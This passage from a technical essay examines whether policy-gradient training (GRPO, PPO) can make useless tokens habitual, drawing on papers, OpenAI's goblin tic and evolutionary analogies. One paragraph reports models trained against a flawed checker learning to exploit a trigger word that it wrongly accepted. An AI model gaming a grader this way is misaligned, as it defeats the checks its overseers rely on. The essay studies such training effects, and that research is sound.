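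The gap shrank, and sometimes reversed, when nearly all the rollouts in a batch failed or nearly all succeeded. This matters for the spandrel account, whose typical case is a hard problem with a single success. A lone success is reinforced most strongly, but the filter then has only one correct rollout, so it can't separate the good reasoning from the tokens that merely accompanied it.

### Two changes to batching

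Cheng and colleagues argue that ordinary training software unintentionally weakens the cancellation. It commonly splits a large batch into smaller ones for successive updates, which can separate rollouts for the same prompt. The model has already changed by the time the later rollouts are used, so they can't exactly cancel the effects of the earlier ones. To fix this, the researchers first kept all the rollouts for a prompt in the same update. They also tried waiting until a batch contained enough correct and enough wrong rollouts, aiming for an even split with two models and at least a quarter of each kind with the third.

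The table gives average scores, in per cent, on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Model | Standard GRPO | Prompts kept together | Rewards balanced | Both changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8 | 42.3 | 42.4 | 45.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.9 | 33.7 | 35.5 | 36.1 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 49.1 | 50.2 | 50.1 | 50.8 |

Both changes raised the average score for every model, and performance dropped when the researchers put correct and wrong rollouts into separate updates. The largest gain came from the 7-billion-parameter model, whose standard training run collapsed, so much of that improvement may reflect greater stability. Some individual benchmarks got slightly worse. Balancing also discards some rollouts, so it changes the training data as well as how the pushes combine. The scores fit the cancellation hypothesis, but they don't measure whether idle tokens became rarer.

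### Correlated but idle

The filter compares correct rollouts with wrong ones, so a token that is merely correlated with success can survive it. Suppose a group has two correct rollouts and six wrong ones, and good reasoning appears in both correct rollouts but in none of the wrong ones. If one of the correct rollouts then stumbles but still reaches the right answer, the stumble gets credit too. The six wrong rollouts don't offset that credit, because none of them reached the point where the stumble might have occurred.

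The other correct rollout, which reached the same point and continued fluently, slightly offsets this credit. In this group, the rollout with the stumble raises the log-odds of stumbling by 1.98hA and the fluent one lowers them by 0.02hA, for a net gain of 1.96hA. If the probability of stumbling is 1%, about one such group in fifty will contain a stumble. The other 49 groups each lower the log-odds by 0.04hA, or 1.96hA in total. The accidental credit therefore averages out over about fifty groups, though the exact balance requires that the stumble has no effect on success and that its probability stays roughly constant over those groups.

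Coupling could also produce accidental credit that does not average out. Suppose the model uses the word "wait" productively when it is about to check its work, and idly when it repeats the word a moment later. Over time, pushes on the idle uses cancel, but pushes on the productive uses do not. Coupling is strongest between surprising uses of the same word, so if the network represents the two contexts similarly, the productive uses could keep making the idle ones more likely. Cheng and colleagues did not test this or follow any idle word over the course of training.

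## What can turn accidental credit into a habit?

On average, the plain policy-gradient update neither raises nor lowers the probability of a token that has no effect on reward, so a chance increase is as likely to reverse as to continue. Some of the changes made to the update in practice bias the average for or against such tokens, while others leave the average unchanged but spread or amplify an increase that has already happened.

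### Padding makes failure cheaper

The original GRPO objective, as noted earlier, divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Without clipping and the penalty for drifting from the reference model, its update is

Δθ ∝ (1/G) Σᵢ (Âᵢ / |oᵢ|) Σₜ ∇ log π(oᵢ,ₜ | sᵢ,ₜ)

where oᵢ,ₜ is token t of rollout i and |oᵢ| is the number of tokens in that rollout. Each token has a weight of Âᵢ / |oᵢ|, so the longer the rollout, the less each token counts. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that this leads the model to prefer brevity when it is right and length when it is wrong.

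Take the earlier group of eight, in which wrong rollouts had an advantage of −0.58 and correct ones +1.73. Suppose two wrong rollouts make the same error, but one stops at 500 tokens and the other adds 500 tokens of idle padding. The table compares them with a similar pair of correct rollouts:

| Rollout | Weight of each token at 500 tokens | Weight of each token at 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | −0.00116 | −0.00058 |
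| Correct | +0.00346 | +0.00173 |

When a rollout is already certain to fail at token 500, the model can still either stop or start padding. The penalties on the two choices would cancel under the plain update, but here stopping gets twice the penalty of padding, so padding becomes more likely on average. In a rollout that has already reached the right answer, stopping gets twice the credit, so padding becomes less likely. If the padding comes before anything has affected the chance of success, these two effects cancel because the group's advantages sum to zero.

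Length normalisation therefore favours idle text only where the chance of success has fallen below the group's average. The stumble in 1a3orn's account follows good reasoning, so the rule slightly discourages it. The effect on a single word is tiny, because one extra token in a rollout of 10,000 changes the weights by about one part in 10,000. Length normalisation is much more likely to produce rambling after a mistake than one odd word after a success.

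Liu and colleagues tested a corrected method, Dr. GRPO, which removes the division by length and the division by the standard deviation. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on mathematics problems. With GRPO, responses kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving. Dr. GRPO limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter. Because Dr. GRPO removes both divisions, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by length. Liu and colleagues also found division by length in all five open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's published objective doesn't include it.

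Other experiments gave similar results. In *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026), wrong responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base tended to be much longer than correct ones when training averaged over each response separately. In *RL in Name Only?* (2025), a simpler fine-tuning method produced longer outputs when it trained on both correct and wrong responses than when it trained on only correct ones. But long wrong answers alone are weak evidence, because *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues, 2025) found them in both reasoning and non-reasoning models. For example, Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 529 tokens when right and 1,107 when wrong on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

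Fatemi and colleagues also dispute the explanation, arguing that a longer response has more terms in its sum as well as a larger divisor. This is true of the response as a whole, and the penalties in the example add up to 0.58 at either length. But the update acts on individual choices, and the choice to pad still gets half the penalty of the choice to stop.

Their own explanation is that a negative advantage makes the end-of-text token less likely, so the model writes on. That can't produce a systematic bias alone, because responses that continue and then fail also make continuing less likely. Their analysis of PPO is more persuasive. When λ is below 1, the final reward fades as it passes back through the response, so a long failure gets roughly the same total penalty as a shorter one. Dividing by length then gives an average loss of about

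L ≈ −R / (T(1 − λ))

where T is the response length and R is the final reward minus the critic's last estimate. For a failure, R is negative, and a longer response lowers the loss.

To test this, they used PPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Every response got a reward of −0.5, and responses grew longer as the loss fell. With GRPO on four unsolvable problems, responses instead shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, because all the advantages were zero and only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remained. So in GRPO, failures can encourage padding only if the group also contains a success.

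Developers can avoid the length bias by dividing by a constant, as Dr. GRPO does. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, still lists this bias among the flaws to fix.

### Rare successes make accidents larger

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, which helps give a lone success its large advantage. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) shows that clipping hardly reduces this effect, because it doesn't limit the size of the advantage.

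The same paper splits the probability of success into two parts:

p = pᵣ + (1 − pᵣ) · p_g

Here pᵣ is the chance that the model reasons its way to the answer, and p_g is the chance that it reaches it another way, such as by guessing. If the model can solve a four-option multiple-choice question only 2% of the time and otherwise guesses at random, its chance of success is 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 0.265, and about 92% of its successes come from guessing. The whole chain of thought in those rollouts gets credit even though it is incidental to the success.

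Failed guesses that follow similar reasoning offset this credit on average, so dividing by the standard deviation doesn't systematically favour idle tokens. But the division makes each step of the random walk larger on hard problems, so an idle habit can drift further before the updates average out.

### What grows when all the credit is accidental?

Random rewards offer a cleaner way to study accidental credit. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with GRPO but assigned each reward at random, as if by coin toss. No token could affect its reward, so the plain update would have averaged zero for every token.

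Even with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards reflected correct answers. Shao and colleagues got similar improvements, though at different speeds, when they randomly rewarded 0.1%, 30% or 70% of responses. Accuracy didn't change when they gave no rewards. Models from other families, such as Llama 3 and OLMo 2, usually barely improved or got worse.

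The habit that grew most clearly was *code reasoning*, in which the model writes Python as part of its working but cannot run it. Before training, it appeared in 65% of responses. Those responses were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for responses without code, so the habit was useful, or at least a sign of success. After training, it appeared in more than 90% of responses. This growth shows that a habit can spread even when the reward is unrelated to it. But code reasoning was already the model's usual approach, so the result is weak evidence about whether an accidental pattern that appears in 1% of responses would also spread.

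### Clipping and reused samples

In the revised version of their paper (2026), Shao and colleagues attribute the growth to clipping. Training software often makes several updates from one batch of rollouts, so the model changes while the samples stay the same. To limit the mismatch, PPO and GRPO compare each token's current probability with its probability when the model sampled it:

ρ = π_new / π_old

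With the usual limit of 0.2, a rewarded token stops contributing to the gradient once ρ exceeds 1.2, and a penalised token stops once ρ falls below 0.8.

Slides for *Spurious Rewards* (2025) give the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Clipping would interrupt a rise only above 1.02, which a probability can't reach, but it interrupts a fall once the probability drops below 0.68. If rewards and penalties arrive at random, the token's probability therefore rises on average.

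A token with probability 0.01 can reach both clipping limits, 0.012 and 0.008. The upper limit is slightly closer on a logarithmic scale (0.18 away, compared with 0.22), so clipping tends to interrupt rises sooner than falls. Clipping can therefore shift the update towards common choices and away from rare ones, whether or not they help.

None of this happens on the first update from a batch, when ρ is exactly 1. Nathan Lambert, a co-author of the paper, similarly traced the effect to taking several gradient steps per batch in Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, since the ratio changes more for low-probability tokens.

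Oertell, Zhan and colleagues isolated the effect in a problem with two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards whichever option had been more likely at the start, while REINFORCE did not. The choice between stumbling and continuing fluently is very similar, and the drift goes against stumbling. The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards. Methods that follow the true policy gradient left its performance flat, while GRPO improved it with one random seed and worsened it with another.

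### Does clipping explain the gains?

In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) doubt that clipping turns accidental credit into a habit. When they repeated the experiment, clipping affected only about 0.1% of tokens. They estimated that the rest of the update was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. Accuracy often improved when they turned clipping off and sometimes fell when they left it on. This conflicts with the original slides, which report little or no average improvement without clipping.

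They did find that clipping made the model's outputs less varied, while training without it made them more varied. This matters more for accidental habits than the disagreement about accuracy does. Both groups found that clipping concentrates probability on outputs the model already favoured, which makes a rare stumble less likely to become a habit. The effect may be small in ordinary training. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that clipping doesn't change the main direction of the average update when the steps are small compared with the clipping limits.

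Chen and colleagues suggest instead that stronger models gain because random rewards fall on fewer wrong responses. However, their formula gives an expected benefit of zero, so it doesn't explain an average gain. The expected loss from random rewards equals all the advantage that accurate rewards would have given to correct responses.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, meaning that the model had seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1-8B. On a benchmark released after the Qwen model, neither model completed any problem word for word. When they trained the Qwen model on newly generated arithmetic problems, random rewards gave no reliable improvement.

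Contamination can't be the whole explanation either. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) obtained gains on synthetic problems in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, using saved versions of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its original training. They trained an earlier and a later version on the same responses with the same random rewards. In 16 runs using the later version's responses, the earlier version gained an average of 2.9 percentage points and the later one gained 13.7. The effect of the same accidental credit depended on what the model had already learned.

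Individual runs also varied widely. With responses from the earlier version, the later version's accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80.0% in one run, but by only 4.5 points on average. One would expect this if random updates occasionally push a model into a useful habit it has already partly learned. Mao and colleagues measured accuracy, so their experiment doesn't show whether useless habits vary in the same way.

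### The goblins

Shared parameters can also spread a habit. When training rewards a word in one setting, the model may start using it in others. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) provides the best-documented example.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. Researchers began checking for verbal tics, and one who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked to include those words. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't seem alarming at the time, but mentions of the creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4.

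The researchers traced the mentions of "goblin" to "Nerdy", an optional ChatGPT personality instructed to be playful and to undercut pretension. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of "goblin". It averaged about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The personality's instructions explained part of this, but OpenAI also suspected that training contributed. Its researchers used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with creatures higher.

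The reward therefore favoured the words, though OpenAI hadn't intended this. Mentioning goblins raised the score, so the words weren't incidental tokens that got credit for the rest of the answer. The case is evidence of how a verbal habit spreads, but not of how one could start by accident.

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. To see whether the habit was spreading, the researchers tracked the words during training with and without those instructions. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both settings. This is what we would expect if training raised the words' log-odds by the same amount everywhere. Adding 1 to a rare word's log-odds multiplies its probability by about 2.7, whether it started at 1% or 0.01%.

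Sharing parameters doesn't by itself favour tokens that serve no purpose. A word's use spreads from a source, such as a reward that favours the word or a setting where it is useful. The word can then become more common in places where it serves no purpose. Anyone who looked only at ordinary ChatGPT conversations would have found many mentions of goblins with no apparent purpose, and might have thought they were accidental.

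*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of errors in automatic grading, describes a more controlled case in which Egashira and colleagues trained models on arithmetic tasks with a checker that wrongly accepted responses containing a trigger word. With "python" as the trigger, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger brought and how often the model used it initially. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. By this measure, a word that doesn't affect reward should not become a habit.

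### From one model to the next

Developers often use outputs from one round of training as examples in another. This *supervised fine-tuning* trains a model to predict the example text, which raises the probability of every token in it. OpenAI describes this loop for the goblins: training rewarded playful outputs, some of which contained the tic, and the tic became more common. The outputs then went into the fine-tuning data, which strengthened the tic again.

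OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favoured mentions of creatures and filtered these words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Although it never launched with the Nerdy personality, it mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4 did, so OpenAI had to add an instruction to Codex to suppress them.

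The published figures don't separate the effect of the fine-tuning data from that of the original reward. Still, the loop could plausibly keep a habit going after its cause is gone, and it would work just as well for a habit that began by accident.

Fine-tuning a model on an unfiltered sample of its own text produces an average update of zero, for the same reason that an idle choice gets no push on average. An idle token that occurs 1% of the time will make up about 1% of the relevant examples, so the fine-tuning doesn't by itself make the token more common. The token becomes more common if developers select examples by a standard that favours it, as with the playful outputs.

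A new model trained on enough of an old model's outputs learns the old model's frequencies. Suppose random drift raised a stumble from 1% to 2.7% in one model. Its successor would start with the stumble at about 2.7%, without any further reward for it. The successor's own training could then move that frequency up or down. Random changes could accumulate this way over several generations, though the expected change would still be zero unless selection favoured the stumble.

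### When one repeat leads to another

Repetition can also grow while the model is writing. Xu, Liu and colleagues studied this in *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022), using a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. They fed the model up to 100 copies of a sentence and measured the probability it gave to each token of the next copy. They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 made of random tokens.

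After the sentence had appeared once, more than 90% of its tokens became more likely. Their probabilities kept rising with each further copy until they levelled off. Xu and colleagues call this the *self-reinforcement effect*. It was stronger for sentences that started with a higher probability, but it appeared even with random tokens. Only about 0.02% of sentences in the Wikipedia text are consecutive repeats, so the effect does not simply reflect a common habit in human writing.

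The effect seems to depend on other kinds of repetition in the training text. *Mitigating the Learning Bias towards Repetition by Self-Contrastive Training for Open-Ended Generation* (2023) compared models trained on ordinary text, random text and text without repetition. Those trained on ordinary or random text became more likely to repeat a sentence the more often it had appeared, and fell into loops. Those trained on text without repetition reused earlier sentences but did not get stuck.

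This could make a small change conspicuous. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 1% chance of repeating a word at some point in its reasoning. After the first repeat, the chance of a second is 50%, then 80% for a third and 90% for each later one. Runs average 5.5 repeats, including the first, and about 19% of them reach ten or more. If lucky credit raises the chance of the first repeat from 1% to 2.7%, long runs also become 2.7 times as common, even if training doesn't change the chances of continuing a run.

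The later repeats would get little reinforcement anyway, because a repeat with a probability of 0.9 gets only about a tenth as much as a very surprising token. Most of the credit goes to the first repeat. Training can therefore lead a model to repeat a word thirty times in a row just by making one unlikely choice slightly more likely, without strongly rewarding long repetition.

These experiments used older models without reinforcement learning and examined repeated sentences rather than repeated words. Xu and colleagues also focused mainly on models that always choose the most likely next token. Rollouts in reinforcement learning use random sampling, which gives the model more chances to leave a loop. Endless repetition would also leave no space for an answer, and training on those failed rollouts would tend to make the first repeat less likely.

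## Is "spandrel" the right comparison from evolution?

1a3orn took the word *spandrel* from evolutionary biology, which has several names for features that spread without being useful. Each name implies a different history, so the one we choose for an odd token affects what we should expect to find in its training record.

### The spaces under the dome

The biologists Gould and Lewontin borrowed the word "spandrel" from architecture in *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979). The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on four round arches, which leave four tapering triangular spaces between the arches and the dome. Each space holds a mosaic of an evangelist, with a man below pouring water from a pitcher. Gould and Lewontin argued that the spaces exist because a dome on arches has to leave them, and that the mosaicists then used them so well that a visitor might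 think the spaces were made for the mosaics.

Gould and Lewontin criticized the habit of dividing an organism into traits and inventing a purpose for each one. They compared it to the reasoning of Voltaire's Dr Pangloss, who thinks noses were made to carry spectacles. They accepted natural selection as the most important mechanism of evolution, but objected that when one story about a trait's purpose failed, biologists replaced it with another of the same kind.

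One of Gould and Lewontin's examples was a study in which David Barash put a stuffed male bluebird near two nests on three occasions. The resident males attacked it less each time. Barash argued that a male has less reason to fear a rival once the eggs are laid. Gould and Lewontin pointed out that the birds might have recognised the dummy, and that Barash could have checked by showing it to a male for the first time after the eggs were laid.

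The philosopher Daniel Dennett replied in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995) that this account of the architecture was wrong. He said that the curved triangles in St Mark's are properly called pendentives, and that the builders could have used other supports, such as small arches across the corners. He thought they chose pendentives because the smooth surface suited mosaics, which would make them adaptations. Gould answered in *The exaptive excellence of spandrels as a term and prototype* that the number and rough shape of the spaces were unavoidable, whatever filled them. Steadman adds in *The spandrels of San Marco (or rather, the pendentives)* that Dennett's alternatives would have worked only for much smaller domes, and that pendentives carry the dome's weight to the columns.

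The masonry matters little to biology, but it shows that a by-product can have an important function. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* (2025) makes the same point about Gould and Lewontin's definition, which covers any by-product of selection for something else, whether or not it has a function. 1a3orn uses "spandrel" more narrowly, for tokens that do nothing.

We also can't assume a trait is a by-product just because nobody can think of a use for it. *Consciousness at sea* (2025) cites the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd's argument that a by-product explanation needs a detailed account of what links the by-product to the useful trait. For a token, that means explaining why learning the useful reasoning would also make the token more common.

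### Four histories for a useless token

Three other biological ideas compete with the spandrel:

| Idea | In biology | For a token | What the training record would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spandrel | A by-product that the organism's construction ties to a selected trait | Learning the useful reasoning also makes the token more likely | The token becomes more common whenever the reasoning does, in every training run |
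| Vestige | A remnant of something that once worked | The token used to help, and stayed after the model stopped needing it | Removing the token hurts early in training but not later |
| Hitchhiking | A neutral gene spreads because it lies close to a favoured one | The token gets credit because it happened to appear beside useful reasoning | The token jumps in probability after a success that contained it |
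| Drift | A neutral variant spreads by chance | The token happens to get more upward pushes than downward ones | The token's probability wanders, and differs between runs |

Gould and Lewontin give a clear example of a by-product in mice. When breeders select only for body size, brain size also changes in a regular proportion because the two grow together, so there is no need to explain separately why a larger brain was useful.

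Gould and Lewontin's best-known example of a vestige is the tyrannosaur's tiny front legs, which are reduced versions of its ancestors' working limbs. The animal may have used them for something, but that wouldn't explain why they shrank. The long, abandoned attempts at programming problems that Biddulph called vestigial reasoning match this idea of a vestige fairly well, if the model really did once use them. A stumble isn't a vestige in this sense because it never helped the model.

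Drift occurs because populations are finite, so the frequencies of gene variants change through random sampling even when no variant is better. Gould and Lewontin note that even a harmful variant can take over if its disadvantage is no more than roughly one divided by the population size. Something similar should hold for tokens. A repetition that slightly lowers the chance of success could still become common if the noise in training is much larger than the harm.

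### How a neutral gene gets a lift

Hitchhiking sounds closest to 1a3orn's story, in which a stumble benefits from the good reasoning just before it. In the standard analysis, *The hitch-hiking effect of a favourable gene* (1974), Maynard Smith and Haigh imagined a favourable mutation appearing in a single individual. Offspring inherit long stretches of chromosome together, so the neutral variants that happened to lie beside the mutation spread with it.

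*Recombination*, the exchange of segments between chromosomes during reproduction, gradually breaks this link. Let c be the chance per generation that recombination separates the two genes, s the advantage of the favourable mutation and p₀ its initial frequency. Maynard Smith and Haigh found that when c is small compared with s, the neutral variant that was *not* beside the mutation ends up at about

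(c / s) · ln(1 / p₀)

times its original frequency. The hitchhiker takes the rest.

In one of their worked cases, the population is a million, the selective advantage s is 0.1 and the recombination rate c is 0.001, which gives an exact factor of 0.134. If a neutral variant starts at 1% and the beneficial mutation appears beside it, the rival variant falls from 99% to about 13%, so the neutral one rises to about 87% without being useful. With c at 0.005, the factor is 0.513 and the neutral variant reaches only 49%. Charlesworth (2008), in *A hitch-hiking guide to the genome*, summarises the condition for hitchhiking as a ratio of recombination to selection well below 1.

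This looks like a way around the averaging argument, but it isn't one. The mutation appears in a random individual, so it has only a 1% chance of landing beside the rare variant. In the other 99% of cases it lands beside the common one, and the rare variant falls from 1% to about 0.13%. The average over both outcomes is

0.01 × 86.7% + 0.99 × 0.134% = 1.0%

which is where the variant began. A stumble has the same arithmetic, with a rare large gain and many small losses that cancel it. Hitchhiking explains how one particular neutral variant became common. It gives no reason to expect neutral variants in general to become more common.

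### Useless bits in a genetic algorithm

Hitchhiking also occurs in *genetic algorithms*, which search for a solution by keeping a population of candidate strings, copying the high-scoring ones, and mixing and mutating the copies. Like an outcome reward, the score applies to the whole string.

In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest tested a genetic algorithm on a problem designed to suit it. Each candidate solution was a string of 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block scored 8 points if all its bits were 1 and nothing otherwise, so the best possible score was 64. They expected the algorithm to find complete blocks in different strings and combine them.

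The algorithm took 61,334 evaluations on average to find the best string. A much simpler method, which changed one random bit at a time and kept the change unless the score fell, took 6,179. The algorithm was slower because once a string had a complete block, its high score led to many copies, which included any 0s elsewhere in the string. Those 0s didn't lower the score at the time, because an incomplete block adds nothing to it. But as they spread, the population lost the 1s it needed to complete the remaining blocks.

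Mitchell and colleagues also analysed an idealised algorithm that is given the blocks that matter in advance. It draws a fresh random string each time and saves only the newly completed blocks, so nothing can hitchhike. By their formula, it would need about 700 evaluations. A real algorithm doesn't have this information, but in their preliminary runs hitchhiking fell significantly when they used a larger population, weaker selection and 24 meaningless bits between neighbouring blocks. They made these changes together, so the runs don't show how much each one helped.

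The experiment is good evidence that selecting whole sequences can spread useless parts, and that this can slow learning even when the parts look harmless. It is weaker evidence about policy gradients, because a genetic algorithm copies a successful string almost exactly, whereas a model trained with policy gradients generates each rollout from scratch.

### Which idea fits a stumble?

That difference weakens the case for hitchhiking. In the worked example from genetics, the neutral variant stays with its useful neighbour in 999 of every 1,000 transmissions, and even genes on different chromosomes stay together half the time. A model that repeats its good reasoning samples the next word afresh, so if the stumble has a probability of 1%, it follows that reasoning only once in 100 times. The update raises that probability only slightly.

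A stumble in one successful rollout resembles genetic hitchhiking, but its course over many rollouts is more like drift. Good reasoning nearby makes each change in the stumble's probability larger, without consistently pushing it up or down. The geneticist John Gillespie called the cumulative effect of many random hitchhiking events *genetic draft*, which is probably the closest biological match to 1a3orn's stumble.

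The stumble isn't a spandrel in Gould and Lewontin's sense. A spandrel is an unavoidable by-product, like the four spaces left when a dome rests on four arches, whereas a model can reason well without repeating a word afterwards. Dennett offers a better architectural comparison. In his example, a builder flips a coin to decide which side of a door gets the hinges, other builders copy the result, and latchmakers start making latches only for doors hinged on the left. The custom has no purpose, but changing it would now cause trouble.

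When training reinforces the useful uses of a word, as in the earlier example of "wait", the coupling between uses would make the idle ones more likely too. Those idle uses would be closer to a real spandrel, because they would be a by-product of how the model is built. This version of the hypothesis is consistent with the averaging argument, but it applies only to words that are useful in some contexts.

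### When a useless feature finds a use

In *Exaptation*, Gould and Vrba (1982) noted that biologists used "adaptation" both for features that evolved by selection for their present role and for features that are merely useful now. They proposed the term *exaptation* for a feature that arose for another reason, or for none, and later became useful. Feathers are a common example, since they may have kept animals warm before any animal used them to fly.

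1a3orn's suggestion that an odd token could start as an accident and later become useful is the same idea. Drift could speed up the change. Once a token starts to help, its rise no longer depends on luck, and the average push on it is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its probability. A token that has drifted from 1% to 2.7% is therefore pushed upward more than two and a half times as fast as one still at 1%.

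A feature can acquire a use after it arises (exaptation), so it is risky to infer a token's origin from its present effect. Gould and Lewontin point out that even if blushing evolved because it helps people attract mates, that wouldn't explain why blood is red.

An incidental feature may vary less once it becomes useful. Gould and Lewontin describe the palaeontologist Adolf Seilacher's work on a zigzag pattern found in the shells of many molluscs. In most species the pattern seems to do nothing, and in some it is invisible because the animal lives buried in sediment. In one species it serves as camouflage, and there it varies much less. By analogy, a model might use a token more consistently after the token becomes useful, though a strong habit could look consistent too.

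### Skinner's pigeons

Psychologists have argued at length about accidental reinforcement. In 1948, B. F. Skinner reported an experiment in which hungry pigeons got five seconds of access to food every 15 seconds, whatever they did. Six of the eight birds developed distinct routines. One turned counter-clockwise around the cage, and another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner. Skinner called this a sort of superstition because the bird behaves "as if there were a causal relation" between its action and the food (reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 40*, 2024).

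Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe Skinner's explanation as a positive feedback loop. A bird happens to be turning when food arrives, so it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when food next arrives. This is almost exactly how 1a3orn's stumble is supposed to become a habit.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) re-examined the experiment and watched the birds more closely. They found that different pigeons ended up behaving much the same way, typically pecking as the next delivery approached. They explained this by proposing that an animal responds to a signal for food much as it responds to food, which Timberlake and Lucas call stimulus substitution. Pigeons peck at food, and here the time since the last delivery was the signal. On this view, the food schedule brought out behaviour that pigeons already had, and no accidental pairing was needed. Steele (2019) notes that Skinner's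 report left out many details of the method.

A letter in the Association for Psychological Science's *Letter/Observer Forum* goes further, arguing that animals learn a response only when it makes the reward more likely than not responding would. The average policy-gradient update depends on the same comparison, so it too does not reinforce behaviour that makes no difference to the reward.

The pigeons show that an odd habit and a reward together don't prove accidental credit. Language models also have habits before policy-gradient training starts, and a repeated word after good reasoning might come from the self-reinforcing repetition that Xu and colleagues found.

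Skinner's argument depended on each bird having its own routine. Researchers could check for the same variation in models by training several copies of one model on the same problems with different random seeds. If accidental credit is responsible, the copies should pick up different odd words. If they all pick up the same ones, the source is more likely to be a shared starting tendency, a hidden use, or a spandrel in the strict sense.

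### There is no population

All of these evolutionary ideas concern populations, in which individuals carry different variants and some leave more descendants than others. A policy-gradient update changes the parameters of a single model. The rollouts in a batch are a little like a population, but they leave no descendants and are discarded after training uses them.

Genetic drift is weaker in larger populations, while drift in a model depends mainly on the step size and the number of rollouts per update, both of which developers choose. Another difference is that a gene variant that disappears from a population stays lost unless mutation or migration brings it back, whereas a model always gives the fluent continuation some probability, even after a stumble has become the usual choice.

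Shared parameters have no good counterpart in genetics. A gene variant spreads by descent, so it can't appear in a family that never inherited it, whereas a model's habit can spread to settings where training never rewarded it, as the goblin habit did.

When developers train several versions of a model and keep the one that scores best, the versions are more like a population. The developers then copy the whole winning model, including both its useful and its useless verbal habits. A tic that had become more common by chance in that version would reach every user of the released model, even if none of the other versions had it.

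## What has been seen in trained models?

Several groups have reported odd or unnecessary text in the output of models trained by reinforcement learning. The most direct evidence about accidental credit comes from reports that track a habit during training or compare successful rollouts with failed ones. A strange phrase in a finished model is weaker evidence because it could have many causes. The goblin habit is well documented, but in that case the reward itself favoured the words.

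### Checking an answer that is already right

In *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied what a model writes after it has found the correct answer. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers and correct formatting. A program went through each chain of thought sentence by sentence and marked the first point where it could extract the correct answer. The researchers then counted words related to checking and verifying before and after that point.

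Both counts rose during training. In one example, the model is given a problem about a walk that takes 3 hours and 24 minutes. Early in training, it answers 344 minutes. Later, it adds a conversion step and correctly answers 204. Later still, it gives 204, writes "Wait, let's ensure all steps are accurate", reworks the problem and gives 204 again.

At the start of training, successful rollouts also repeated their final answer slightly more often than failed rollouts for the same prompt. Wei and colleagues argue that this difference was enough to start a feedback loop, because GRPO gives the same credit to the reasoning that found the answer and to the repetition that followed it.

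This is the closest published match to 1a3orn's account, but success itself could produce the difference. A failed rollout that wavers between several answers may reach its final one late and have little room to repeat it. Among rollouts that have already found the right answer, those that stop and those that keep checking get the same reward if the checking doesn't change the answer. The updates to the choice between stopping and checking then cancel on average, no matter how strongly repetition correlates with success across the whole group.

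The growth has at least two other possible explanations. The first is that the model has no confirmation that its first answer is right, so a habit of checking helps when that answer is wrong. Looking only at text after correct answers shows the cases where checking was unnecessary and misses those where it helped. The second explanation is coupling, in which useful checks before the answer make the same words more likely after it. The two counts rose together, which fits either explanation.

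### Editing the rollouts

Wei and colleagues sampled four rollouts per prompt and tried to make a shortened copy of each, to separate success from the extra checking. Their method starts where the correct answer first appears and adds the words "Final Answer" after successive sentences until the model closes its reasoning with that answer. It keeps the reasoning up to that point, deletes the rest and has the model write its final response again. A successful copy scores 1, an unshortened correct rollout scores 0 and a wrong one scores −1. The method produced an acceptable copy for 87.2% of rollouts.

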